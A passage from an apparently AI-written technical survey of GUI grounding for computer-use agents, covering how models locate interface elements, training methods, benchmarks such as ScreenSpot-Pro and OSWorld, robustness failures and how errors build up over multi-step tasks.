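| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

Labels raised GPT-5 mini's success rate by almost 30 points compared with coordinates. But GPT-5.4 did better with coordinates, by 6.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.3), as did GPT-5.4 mini, by 2.4 points. This pattern makes sense if labels mainly compensate for inaccurate clicking. A model that already clicks accurately gains little from labels, and it loses the ability to click or drag to an arbitrary point.

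Every model did better with the tree than with labels, Qwen3-VL-235B by more than 22 points. This agrees with what Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 with a much weaker model, and it is the most consistent result in these comparisons. But the tasks probably favour the tree, because nearly all of the pages use well-known component libraries, and ordinary websites are often less carefully described. The tasks are also very short, with a median of two steps for a person, so they show little about how errors build up over a long job.

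There does not seem to be a recent desktop comparison of this size. *ProjGuard* (Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety monitoring, included a smaller one on desktop tasks that contained prompt injections. GPT-5.2 completed 59.0 per cent of the tasks with plain screenshots, 59.0 with screenshots and the tree, and 56.4 with labels. For Claude Opus 4.5 the rates were 61.5, 68.0 and 56.4 per cent. Labels did not improve completion for either model. Completion rates in the study varied by 3 or 4 points between groups of tasks, so GPT-5.2's 2.6-point drop with labels may be chance. Claude's 11.6-point gap between the tree and labels is less likely to be.

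Some general-purpose models still struggled to give accurate coordinates in 2025. In a test from *D-GARA* (2025), a benchmark of how GUI agents handle interruptions, agents chose an action from a screenshot, then either gave the coordinates themselves or took them from an XML file that listed the elements. Gemini 2.5's success rate fell by almost 35 per cent when it had to give its own coordinates. The drop was smaller for AgentCPM-GUI, which was trained specifically to operate interfaces. The test did not include labels, but it suggests that training is why newer models can do without them.

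### Which agents still use labels

Recent desktop agents mostly work without labels. The main tests in *OS-Omni* use plain screenshots. *CutVerse* (2026), a benchmark of media-editing tasks, also gives screenshots to Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3-VL, UI-TARS 1.5 and EvoCUA, and each model returns coordinates in its own format. The commercial desktop tools from Anthropic and Google also take coordinates.

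Browser agents now often identify elements by references from the accessibility tree, where they once used numbered labels. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) gives agents both the tree and a screenshot, and its standard click action specifies an element from the tree. Vardanyan describes the same combination in browser agents generally, with the screenshot supplying information the tree lacks.

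Some browser agents still receive labels, usually with text. In *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of work in Salesforce's business software, agents that ran on the browser-use framework got a screenshot with numbered labels and a matching list of elements from the DOM, while agents that controlled the whole desktop got an ordinary screenshot.

Marks are also used to check a click before the agent makes it. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), a program draws a red circle at the position of each proposed click, and a second model judges whether clicking there fits the instruction. Each proposed click has its own copy of the screenshot, with one circle and no numbers, so the second model cannot confuse one label with another. That mistake was behind 46 of the 100 failures in SeeAct.

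## Predicting the click position directly

A model can look at the plain screenshot and give the click position directly, instead of choosing among numbered labels. Newer models do this far more accurately than GPT-4V did, largely because developers trained them on huge numbers of examples, each with a screenshot, a description and the matching position.

Li, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *GoClick*, write the task as a function:

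*c* = *g*(*I*, *L*; φ)

Here *I* is the screenshot, *L* is the description of the element, and φ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The output *c* is either a point to click or a box around the element.

### Coordinates written as text

A vision model cuts the screenshot into small square patches and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its content. The language model processes these lists together with the description, then writes its answer as ordinary text, for example "x=620, y=420". The application reads the two coordinates and moves the mouse to that position.

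Some models give the click position in pixels. Others use fractions of the screen's width and height, or whole numbers on a grid from 0 to 1000, as Google's current models do. Fractions and grids have the advantage that a point's coordinates don't depend on the screen's resolution.

A model that outputs a box gives two opposite corners, and the application usually clicks the centre. *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Model in GUI World* (Lei, Gao and Shou, 2025) presents a locator that works this way, with coordinates given as fractions of the screen's width and height. For example, a box from 0.06 to 0.12 across and from 0.15 to 0.20 down has its centre at (0.09, 0.175), which is pixel (346, 378) on a 3840 by 2160 screen.

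Rounding click positions to a 0 to 1000 grid loses little precision. On a screen 3840 pixels wide, one grid unit is 3.84 pixels, so rounding to the nearest unit moves a click horizontally by at most 1.92 pixels. A 24-pixel icon is about six units wide, so it is still easy to hit.

Shrinking the screenshot does more damage. If the application reduces the image to 1280 pixels across, the icon becomes 8 pixels wide, and each pixel of error in the reduced image becomes three on the screen. A click aimed at the icon's centre will miss if it is off by more than four of the reduced pixels. The model may also be unable to tell what the icon is, because it fills only about a twelfth of a patch 28 pixels square.

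Writing positions as text also makes training less direct. The usual method raises the probability of the exact correct text without accounting for distance on the screen. If the correct value is 620 and the model writes numbers digit by digit, 619 is one pixel off but has two wrong digits, while 920 is 300 pixels off and has only one. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Actor*, add that any point inside a button is a valid click, yet this training treats every point but one as a mistake.

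### Supervised training on millions of elements

In supervised training, the model sees the correct answer to each example, and the training program adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. For a screenshot *I*, a description *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it minimises

loss = −Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*, *I*)

*Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents UGround, a model that takes a screenshot and a description of an element and writes the element's pixel coordinates as text. UGround was trained on 10 million elements from 1.3 million screenshots.

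Ten million elements are too many to describe by hand, so most of the examples come from web pages, whose code records where each element is. Gou and colleagues' conference slides show this process for one button. The page's code gives its type and the name "menu". A model that accepts images describes the picture as three horizontal lines, a common sign for a menu, and a language model shortens this to "three-line menu icon". Fixed rules then add that the icon is in the top left corner, to the left of the text "90.5". The result pairs a description like one a person might give with the position the browser supplied.

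Without the main set of this web data, UGround's accuracy fell from 81.4 to 73.4 per cent. Once trained, the model runs only once for each click.

More data is not always better, however. Li and colleagues collected 10.8 million examples for GoClick but got higher accuracy by training on a selected 3.8 million. Among other things, they removed examples with outdated interface designs. In *GUI-Spotlight*, Lei, Xu and colleagues (2025) put UGround's data through a series of quality filters, and only about half of it passed. The other half was not necessarily faulty, because one filter discarded every target that covered less than 1 per cent of its image, and most icons on a large screen are far smaller than that.

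### Rewards for landing inside the target

Reinforcement learning replaces the single correct answer with a score. The model answers the same request several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. For clicks, the score is usually 1 if the point is inside the target's box and 0 otherwise. On the payment page, the "Pay invoice" button runs from 560 to 680 across and from 400 to 440 down. A click at (600, 415) scores 1, as does a click at the exact centre, (620, 420). A click at (705, 420) lands on "Pay all" and scores 0.

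Many of these projects use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer's reward *r*ᵢ with the others in its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Training makes an answer more likely if its *A*ᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one click out of four hits the target, its *A*ᵢ is about 1.73 and that of each miss is about −0.58. If all four hit or all four miss, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that example, so training works best on examples the model gets right some of the time.

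Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGrounder*, extend this with a task in the opposite direction, in which the model sees a position and describes what is there. They first gave Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, supervised training in both directions on 4.5 million examples. They then selected about 63,000 examples of middling difficulty for reinforcement learning, which has four steps:

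1. Given the screenshot and the target's true position, the model writes four instructions for that element.
2. A program scores how close each instruction is in meaning to the original. An instruction below 0.85 earns no reward, and the original takes its place in the next step.
3. The model tries four times to find the element from each instruction, and earns a reward for each click inside the target's box.
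4. An instruction keeps its score for meaning only if at least one of its four clicks returned to the target.

The last step, which Shi and colleagues call cycle consistency, catches instructions that sound right but name the wrong element. "Click the Pay all button" is worded much like "Click the Pay invoice button" and might pass the second step, but it would get no reward because it would send the clicks to the wrong button. The comparison with the original is also needed, because without it the model could drift into odd phrasings that only it can follow.

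The researchers compared several ways of training the same model, using its average accuracy on five benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.2 |
| Supervised, locating only | 66.9 |
| Supervised, locating and describing | 67.6 |
| The same, then a simple reward for hitting the box | 70.5 |
| The same, then BiGrounder's rewards for locating only | 70.9 |
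| The same, then both directions without cycle consistency | 70.1 |
| The same, then both directions with cycle consistency | 72.8 |

Reinforcement learning on locating alone added 3.3 points, and the full cycle added another 1.9. Without the consistency check, adding practice in describing made the model slightly worse. The average gain from supervised training is less solid than it appears, because nearly all of it came from one benchmark, UI-Vision, where accuracy rose from 26.9 to 39.9 per cent. On ScreenSpot-v2, accuracy fell from 93.5 to 91.2 per cent.

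Training a model to describe may not always help it locate. Li and colleagues found that it made GoClick worse at locating, and they removed the description task from the training data. With only 230 million parameters, GoClick may be too small to learn both tasks well.

Attempts to refine the reward have helped little. Lei and colleagues found that rewarding clicks more when they were near the centre of the target slightly lowered GUI-Spotlight's accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried two rewards based on distance from the centre. One did 0.9 points worse than the simple reward and the other 0.3 points better.

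BiGrounder needs extra computation only during training, when the model must produce 20 outputs for each example (four instructions and 16 clicks). In use, it makes one pass per click, like UGround. It is also less sensitive to wording than the original model. In a test with four equivalent instructions for each of 564 elements, BiGrounder found 60.5 per cent of the elements from all four instructions, compared with 56.0 per cent for the original model. But for about 15 per cent of the elements, BiGrounder still succeeded with some wordings and failed with others.

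### Choosing patches instead of writing numbers

GUI-Actor writes a special marker instead of coordinates. An added component compares the model's internal representation of that marker with each patch of the screenshot and assigns each patch an attention weight. The weights add up to 1, and the patches with the highest weights show where to click.

The training signal is the target's box. Every patch that the box touches counts as correct, and the correct patches share the target weight equally. With *p*ᵢ as the target weight of patch *i* and *a*ᵢ as the model's weight, training minimises

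loss = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *a*ᵢ)

alongside the ordinary loss for the text. If patches are 28 pixels square, the "Pay invoice" button touches five columns and two rows of them, so each of the ten patches has a target weight of 0.1. The model can put its weight anywhere on the button at little cost, which removes the problem of the single correct point.

It does not remove the limit that patch size sets. The rightmost of those ten patches runs from 672 to 700, but the button ends at 680. A click at the centre of that patch would land at 686, in the gap between the two buttons.

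Because every patch gets a weight, one pass yields several candidate positions. A second, smaller model checks them in order of weight, using the red-circle method used in *Beyond Binary* to estimate the probability that a click there would fit the instruction. The program takes the first candidate whose probability passes a threshold, which Wu and colleagues set at 0.95 for high-resolution screens and 0.8 for ordinary ones. With 20 candidates, one click can require up to 20 extra model calls.

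On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Actor with 7 billion parameters scored 40.7 per cent without the checker. UI-TARS-72B, which writes coordinates and is about ten times as large, scored 38.1. The two models also differ in training data, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the lead comes from using attention. Changing only the underlying model, from Qwen2-VL to the newer Qwen2.5-VL, raised GUI-Actor's score to 44.6.

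Developers can also train only the added component, which has about 100 million parameters. Leaving the rest of the model unchanged preserves its general abilities, which training on clicks might otherwise weaken. Wu and colleagues report that a model trained this way matched earlier leading models when used with the checker.

### Zooming in before locating

Small targets lose detail when the image shrinks, so a model can look at part of the screen at higher magnification. The program then has to convert the predicted position back to full-screen coordinates. If a crop starts at (2400, 300) on the full screen and the model finds the button at (150, 80) within it, the click goes to (2550, 380). If the crop was enlarged, the program also has to rescale the model's coordinates.

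GUI-Spotlight, AdaZoom-GUI (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2026) and DRS-GUI (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) all do this, but they choose the region differently. The scores below are from ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Method | Model that locates | Extra work for each click | Without zoom (%) | With zoom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Spotlight | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | A model call for each crop | 38.7 | 52.8 |
| AdaZoom-GUI | Its own 4-billion-parameter model | A second pass if the target looks small | 61.6 | 70.6 |
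| DRS-GUI | UGround-V1-7B | OmniParser and a region search | 31.4 | 45.7 |

GUI-Spotlight lets the model choose which part of the image to examine. The model can cut out a rectangle, take a quarter of the image or search for a colour, and each new crop is added to the conversation until the model gives a final position. Untrained models could hardly use these tools, so Lei and colleagues first used supervised training on 2,561 sample dialogues produced by a larger model, then reinforcement learning on about 16,000 more examples.

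Only 30 per cent of GUI-Spotlight's reward depends on the final click, and the rest depends on useful crops and correctly written tool calls. Even so, after about 300 steps of standard reinforcement learning, the model began to write tool calls that the program could not read, and accuracy fell. Adding a supervised loss on the model's own successful answers prevented this.

The 14-point gain in the table may be overstated. Lei and colleagues measured the original UI-TARS-1.5-7B at 38.7 per cent, but Shi and colleagues list the same model at 49.6, which would reduce the gain to about 3 points. On OSWorld-G, which uses ordinary desktop screenshots, GUI-Spotlight improved the average only from 61.9 to 62.7.

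AdaZoom-GUI trains a model to output a click and a box. The reward is a weighted sum of two parts, one for a click inside the true box and one for the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. The program enlarges the area around the click and runs the model again only if the predicted box is small. On the lower-resolution screens of ScreenSpot-v2, zooming every time reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 91.6 per cent, while conditional zooming gave 94.5. Zooming also improved accuracy more than training did, because the underlying model had already scored 59.5 on ScreenSpot-Pro before Pei and colleagues trained it.

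This design cannot recover from a large error in the first pass. If the first click lands too far from the target, the enlarged area will not contain the target, and the second pass can only choose among the wrong elements.

DRS-GUI addresses that problem by searching the screen before any model predicts a position. OmniParser, the element detector described earlier, lists and describes the elements, and a text model scores how well each description matches the instruction. The search can contract the region around good matches, jump to another part of the screen or widen the view. It scores each region on how relevant its elements are, how much of its area they cover, and how concentrated the relevance is in a few of them. It runs for eight rounds and can return to an earlier region if a later one looks worse.

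The locating model receives the best region and makes a single prediction. On average, this region has 64 per cent less area and 54 per cent fewer elements than the full screenshot. On ScreenSpot-v2, accuracy was 87.6 per cent with no search, 89.8 with contracting alone, 91.0 with jumping added and 91.8 with all three moves.

DRS-GUI needs no training and works with existing models, but it inherits OmniParser's mistakes. If OmniParser misses an icon or describes it wrongly, the search is unlikely to look there.

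### One model or two

A single model can plan the action and output the click coordinates, as the commercial desktop tools do. Alternatively, a general model can plan the action and describe the target in words, and a small specialized model such as UGround or GoClick locates it on the screen.

The two-model arrangement is easier to improve, because developers can replace the locator without changing the planner. The models can also run in different places, since GoClick is small enough for a phone while a large model such as GPT-4o plans in the cloud. Li and colleagues report that this pair got more steps right than either proprietary models working alone or the numbered-label method.

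Pei and colleagues measured how much a specialist model adds. Qwen3.5-397B, a very large general model, scored 65.6 per cent on ScreenSpot-Pro when it located elements itself. When it only rewrote the instruction in more detail and the 4-billion-parameter specialist located the element, the score was 69.7 per cent without zoom and 76.8 per cent with it. The large model was apparently better at identifying which element to click than at finding its position.

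The planner's wording is then critical, because the locator usually receives no other information about the task. If the planner writes "click the Pay button" on a page with two, the locator has no basis for choosing between them. A single model would also have the user's request and could infer that only one invoice is due. Rewriting the instruction helps with vague descriptions, but it can also introduce errors. In one of Pei and colleagues' examples, the large model turns "launch a new file explorer" into "click on the 'New Window' option". The model has chosen the element as well as describing it, so a wrong choice here is a planning error.

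A better locator helps with only some failures. Gou and colleagues found that planning caused most of the errors in agents that used UGround. When Shi and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the planner and replaced Qwen3-VL-4B with BiGrounder as the locator, success rose from 68.9 to 72.4 per cent on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and from 40.2 to 42.8 per cent on OSWorld.

Using separate models for planning and grounding makes errors easier to trace. The planner writes a description of the element to click, which a developer can compare with the element that received the click. A single model leaves such a record only if it also describes its target, and that description may not match the coordinates it then outputs.

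Lei, Gao and Shou connect the planner to the locator without using text descriptions. The planner outputs a special marker where a position should go, and the locator receives the planner's internal representation of that marker. This avoids vague descriptions, but a person can't read what the locator receives. It also requires access to the planner's internals, which rules out models available only through an API.

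### Answering that the target is absent

Sometimes the element the planner describes is not visible on the screen. The planner may be wrong about what the page contains, a dialog box may cover the button, or the page may need scrolling. A locator that can only output positions will click on something anyway. In SeeAct, GPT-4V similarly made up numbers for elements that had no label.

Most of the methods described above have this flaw built in. GUI-Actor's attention weights always add up to 1, so some patch has the highest weight even on a blank screen. DRS-GUI always passes on its best region, however poor. GUI-Spotlight can end without an answer, but only when it runs out of rounds.

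AdaZoom-GUI has a null action, which is a click at (0, 0) with a box of zero size. The model is prompted to output it if the target is missing, the task is already done or the instruction is unrelated to the screenshot. The application can recognise this output and return control to the planner, which can scroll, wait or revise its plan. The application must check for the null action before it clicks, because (0, 0) is also a real position in the top left corner of the screen, where there may be a menu.

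A prompt alone may not be enough to make a model use the null action. Each of Pei and colleagues' training examples pairs an instruction with the box of a target that exists, and they report no test of how often the model correctly declines to click. Developers could train a model to decline by pairing screenshots with descriptions of elements that are not in them and rewarding the null action.

The reward for wrong clicks matters as well. Suppose a hit earns 1, the null action earns 0 and a wrong click costs *c*. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, clicking is worth more than declining only when

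*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

When *c* is 0, any guess is worth making, even one with a 5 per cent chance of being right. When *c* is 1, the model should click only if it is more than 50 per cent sure, and when *c* is 9, only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. None of the rewards described above subtracts anything for a wrong position. BiGrounder's reward even gives a tenth of the full amount to a click that misses, because the type of action was right. Having no penalty is harmless when every training example has a target, but it means that the model never learns when not to click.

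Results from 2025 suggest that models better at refusing tasks with no valid target are not necessarily more accurate overall. OSWorld-G includes some of these tasks, and Lei and colleagues list how often models correctly refused them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 38.9 per cent of cases, Seed1.5-VL in 18.5 per cent and Jedi-7B, a model specialised in locating interface elements, in 7.4 per cent. But Gemini had the lowest overall accuracy of the three, at 45.2 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for Seed1.5-VL and 54.1 per cent for Jedi-7B.

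With a checker like GUI-Actor's, the application could also stop when no candidate passes the threshold, instead of clicking the best one. But a strict threshold will reject some correct clicks, and the agent then loses time looking again. That delay is worth accepting for "Pay all", but may not be for a harmless scroll button.

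## How accurate grounding is and which errors remain

The highest reported accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 18.9 per cent in January 2025 to about 93 per cent by September 2026. Yet on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, two of the strongest agents of 2026 fully completed only 31 and 32 per cent of the tasks. Planning accounts for part of the difference, but grounding also fails in ways that average accuracy on fixed screenshots does not reveal.

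### What the score counts

Each item in a grounding benchmark has a screenshot, an instruction and a box around the correct element. The model's answer counts as correct if the point it predicts, or the centre of the box it predicts, lies inside the correct box. Over *N* items,

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ 1(*ŷ*ᵢ ∈ *B*ᵢ)

where *ŷ*ᵢ is the predicted point, *B*ᵢ is the correct box, and 1(·) is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

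The benchmarks below score every miss as 0, regardless of what the click would have done. On the payment page, a click at (690, 420) falls in the gap between the two buttons and does nothing, while a click at (705, 420) lands on "Pay all" and pays every supplier. Two models with equal accuracy can therefore differ greatly in the harm they would do, and that harm is what makes a grounding error a security problem.

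### ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-Pro

ScreenSpot has 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens. ScreenSpot-v2 is the same size but fixes errors and includes new annotations, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). Many of the original screenshots are crops of a larger screen, so the targets are relatively large.

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot. The screenshots cover 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, across three operating systems. People who had used each program for at least five years captured and labelled its screens during their normal work, and at least two annotators reviewed every item.

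The average target in ScreenSpot-Pro covers 0.07 per cent of the screenshot, compared with 2.01 per cent in ScreenSpot. On a 3840 by 2160 screen, those areas equal squares about 76 and 408 pixels wide. The ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots were taken with monitor scaling turned off. Many people use scaling to enlarge the interface on high-resolution displays, so the benchmark's targets are probably harder to locate than those on an ordinary desktop.

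When the benchmark was released, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, found 18.9 per cent of targets. It reached 48.1 per cent when GPT-4o suggested which parts of the screen to search. GPT-4o could evidently predict roughly where a target would be, even though it scored only 0.8 per cent when it gave the coordinates itself. UGround's accuracy fell from 16.5 to 7.7 per cent when the instructions for the same targets were in Chinese.

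### The best scores in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra has the highest reported score on ScreenSpot-Pro, 93.17 per cent. *GroundAnything* (2026), whose own model scored 75.96 per cent, and *GroundingPI* (2026) both report this figure. Because the two figures match to two decimal places, they probably come from one measurement, so the second paper is weak confirmation. However, both papers present competing models, so their researchers had no reason to inflate Astra's score.

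*MHVF* (2026) collects other published results. GPT-5.5 reached 87.9 per cent by cropping the screenshot in stages, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a much smaller model, reached 80.1 per cent by zooming.

Small differences in score between papers mean little. Published scores for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on this benchmark range from 38.7 per cent in the GUI-Spotlight tests to 61.6 per cent in a table in *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026). Different prompts and image sizes could explain some of that spread, and some papers may be quoting a different version of the model.

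*PointerBench* (2026) avoids this problem because one team tested all the models, more than 30 of them, on fine-grained targets. The top three were Claude Fable 5 with 83.2 per cent, Claude Opus 5 with 81.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 77.7. All three exceeded 97 per cent on the spreadsheet items, but on the text items they scored 69.6, 63.2 and 53.4 per cent respectively.

Icons without a text label have been a persistent weakness. When ScreenSpot-Pro launched, OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1 per cent of text targets and 4.0 per cent of icons. Professional programs use many symbols that rarely appear on the web pages models learn from. After extra training, the 35-billion-parameter model in *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) found 72.0 per cent of text targets but only 32.9 per cent of icons.

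ScreenSpot-v2 can no longer separate the leading models. Astra scores 97.88 per cent, and BiGrounder, with only 4 billion parameters, scores 93.9 per cent in tests by Shi and colleagues. Astra scores 86.70 per cent on OSWorld-G.

### Results on whole tasks

OSWorld-Verified is a July 2025 revision of the OSWorld desktop tasks that fixed more than 300 faults. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a page of results collected by gentic.news, lists that model first in June 2026 with 83.4 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.2 per cent and people at 72.4 per cent. This ranking predates GPT-6 Astra. The human figure matches the score of students new to the software on the original OSWorld, so it may predate the repairs, and a higher score does not show that an agent is better than an experienced user.

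OSWorld 2.0 has a partial score, which gives credit for the parts of a task that the agent got right, and a full-completion rate, which counts only tasks completed in full. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists partial scores for runs of up to 500 steps, including one for Yutori's own model. A leaderboard by Steel lists full-completion rates for some models.

| Model | Partial credit (%) | Full completion (%) | Where the figures come from |
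|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9 | not listed | Yutori's list |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6 | not listed | OpenAI's own test |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2 | not listed | Google's own test, on Steel's list |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 31.4 | Snorkel AI's test, on Steel's list |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9 | 32.0 | Yutori's and Steel's lists |

These figures do not give a precise ranking. Google's figure is the best of three runs on a subset of the tasks. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, measured Claude Opus 5 at 68.3 per cent, but Yutori lists it at 70.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports 65.7 per cent and Yutori reports 62.7.

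The gap between partial-credit and task-completion scores is much larger than these discrepancies. Claude Opus 5 earned over two-thirds of the available credit but finished fewer than a third of the tasks. Partial credit could be seriously misleading for a payment, because an agent might open the right invoice and enter the right amount, but then press "Pay all" instead of paying only that invoice.

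Whole-task scores do not show how many failures came from grounding. Planning caused most failures in the earlier tests with SeeAct and UGround, but this may not be true of current agents.

### Choosing a lookalike and inventing a position

*Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues) distinguishes two kinds of grounding error. In a confusion error, the model picks a similar element, such as "Table Tennis" instead of "Tennis". In a fabrication error, it gives a position for an element that is not on the screen, such as 17 November on a calendar that does not show that date.

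The GUI-HalluBench benchmark has 2,000 cases, half in English and half in Chinese. About 40 per cent contain a distractor and 60 per cent ask for an absent element. The table shows results for the English cases.

| Model | Found the target despite a distractor (%) | Declined when the target was absent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2 | 67.8 |
| UGround-7B | 55.7 | 38.0 |
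| UI-TARS-7B | 50.8 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 50.7 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 69.4 |

UGround and UI-TARS, which specialise in operating interfaces, were better than GPT-4o at finding the target but much worse at declining when the target was absent. This is to be expected, since their training had no examples with absent targets. However, the test may exaggerate the problem, because its prompt told models to output only coordinates, and a model that followed this literally could not decline.

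Fine-tuning on data that included 10,000 interfaces with such cases raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average over both languages from 66.0 to 73.0 per cent. Asking the model to list every element before answering needed no training but added only 1.7 points. The fine-tuned model still gave a position in about a quarter of the cases with no target.

### The same element under different conditions

Most benchmarks test each interface element only once, with one description and in one place. Several studies from 2026 varied these conditions and found failures that the usual scores don't reflect. The studies mainly tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size for the strongest commercial models.

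Grounding accuracy can depend on how an instruction is worded. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compares two instructions for each of 390 steps from saved web pages. A direct instruction names the target, while a relational one locates it by a neighbour, as in "click the button above Email". With relational instructions, accuracy fell from 92.8 to 65.8 per cent for GTA1-7B, from 86.9 to 45.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 91.0 to 35.0 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

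UI-TARS-1.5-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training on interfaces, which made it better at direct instructions but worse at relational ones. GTA1-7B, which adds reinforcement learning to UI-TARS, regained the lost performance. Letting UI-TARS reason in words before answering narrowed the gap between its direct and relational scores from 63.3 to 48.7 points.

Jandial and colleagues tested the effect of wording more broadly, with 1,712 descriptions of 100 elements on Windows screens, about 17 per element. They chose elements that were easy to confuse. Across 12 models, the share of clicks outside the target ranged from 13.5 per cent for OpenAI's Operator to 77.4 per cent for Jedi-7B. UI-TARS-1.5-7B beat Operator on ScreenSpot-Pro but missed more often here, on 20.6 per cent of clicks.

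Cropping the image around the target did not help in this test, and UI-TARS's miss rate rose to 33.2 per cent. A crop can remove surroundings the model needs to interpret the description.

**Layout.** Wang, Sikka and colleagues also changed the pages. Shrinking them to 70 per cent, an ordinary browser setting, lowered the three models' accuracy by 3 to 8 points. New styles and button orders had little effect on average accuracy, but in 14.9 per cent of comparisons they changed whether the model hit the target, with 378 hits becoming misses and 320 misses becoming hits. An agent can therefore fail on a redesigned page that it used to handle, even if its benchmark score has not changed.

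Some misses came from identifying elements by appearance. A model might confuse a spreadsheet's formula bar with the browser's search bar, since both are white rectangles near the top of the screen, or click the words "First Name" instead of the field below them. In other cases, the model identified the right element in its reasoning but gave coordinates outside it.

*ScreenHaystack* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how an icon's position on the screen affects the accuracy of five models. It placed the same small icons at each point of a 40 by 40 grid on ten screenshots, in three icon formats, which made 48,000 tests per model. All five models had blind zones, areas where accuracy dropped although the icon and instruction stayed the same, and these areas differed from model to model. Accuracy was below 80 per cent in 45.6 per cent of the grid for Qwen3-VL-32B and in 8.2 per cent of the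 grid for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

The blind zones also predicted failures on real tasks. On ScreenSpot-Pro, models were on average 11.3 points less accurate for targets in the worst fifth of their grid. The researchers then shifted whole screenshots so that the part pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Moving a target into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving one out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that did not move the target across a zone boundary changed accuracy by less than a point, so the wrapped images' odd appearance cannot explain the result. Adding training examples in the weak areas raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 59.5 to 61.5 per cent, while random shifts of the same examples gave 60.4.

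**Overlapping windows.** *WinDeskGround* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2026) tested models with 1,356 instructions on artificial Windows desktops built from 585 real window screenshots. Extra windows alone had little effect, and the three best models stayed between 70 and 80 per cent accurate with up to 12 windows open. Covering the target reduced accuracy much more, from above 75 per cent when the target was fully visible to below 20 per cent when only 30 to 50 per cent of it showed.

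The best three models scored between 7 and 11 per cent at the hardest of five levels, which has 10 to 15 windows, heavy overlap and many lookalikes. Human checkers found that about a fifth of the boxes at this level were inaccurate and 15.4 per cent of the items had more than one valid target. These faults are too few to account for such low scores.

In the failures the researchers examined, UGround gave no indication in its output that anything was wrong. When another window half covered the "Paste" option, it clicked a fully visible icon elsewhere. Asked for the "Like" button of a video in the foreground, it picked an identical button in a window behind. A real agent could bring a covered window to the front, but a test on single screenshots does not allow this.

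**Image quality.** Near-perfect scores also depend on clean screenshots. In *GlassGround*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) photographed each of 536 phone screens 16 times, using four head-worn devices in four kinds of light. On the same 3,250 tasks, ten open models averaged 94.8 per cent with the screenshots and 48.5 per cent with the photographs. On a smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score fell from 97.2 to 70.3 per cent. Smaller targets, tilted screens and visible backgrounds explained only about a third of the open models' drop. This matters mostly for assistants in smart glasses, because a desktop agent receives its screenshots directly.

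### How errors accumulate

A task succeeds only if enough of its steps do. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent and the agent cannot recover from an error, the chance of finishing *n* steps is

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

An agent that is 99 per cent accurate on each step has about an 82 per cent chance of completing 20 steps. At 95 per cent accuracy, the chance falls to about 36 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance, the agent would need to be about 99.5 per cent accurate on each step.

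This calculation is too pessimistic for most tasks, because agents can often correct a mistake. Suppose the agent notices and undoes a wrong click with probability *r*. The chance of success becomes

P(success) = [*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*]ⁿ

An agent with 95 per cent accuracy per step that recovers from four out of five errors has an 82 per cent chance of completing a 20-step task, the same as an agent with 99 per cent accuracy and no recovery. The agent that recovers needs more time, and each correction is another click that can miss.

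An agent has to notice an error before it can recover from it. If a click opens a settings menu instead of an invoice, the mistake is obvious in the next screenshot, but opening the neighbouring supplier's invoice is easy to miss because the page looks almost exactly as expected. Errors can also repeat, since a model that misses a button in one of its blind zones is likely to miss it again on the second attempt.

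Some actions cannot be undone at all, such as sending a message, making a payment or permanently deleting a file. If a fraction *q* of wrong clicks trigger one of these, then over *n* steps

P(at least one irreversible error) = 1 − [1 − (1 − *p*)*q*]ⁿ

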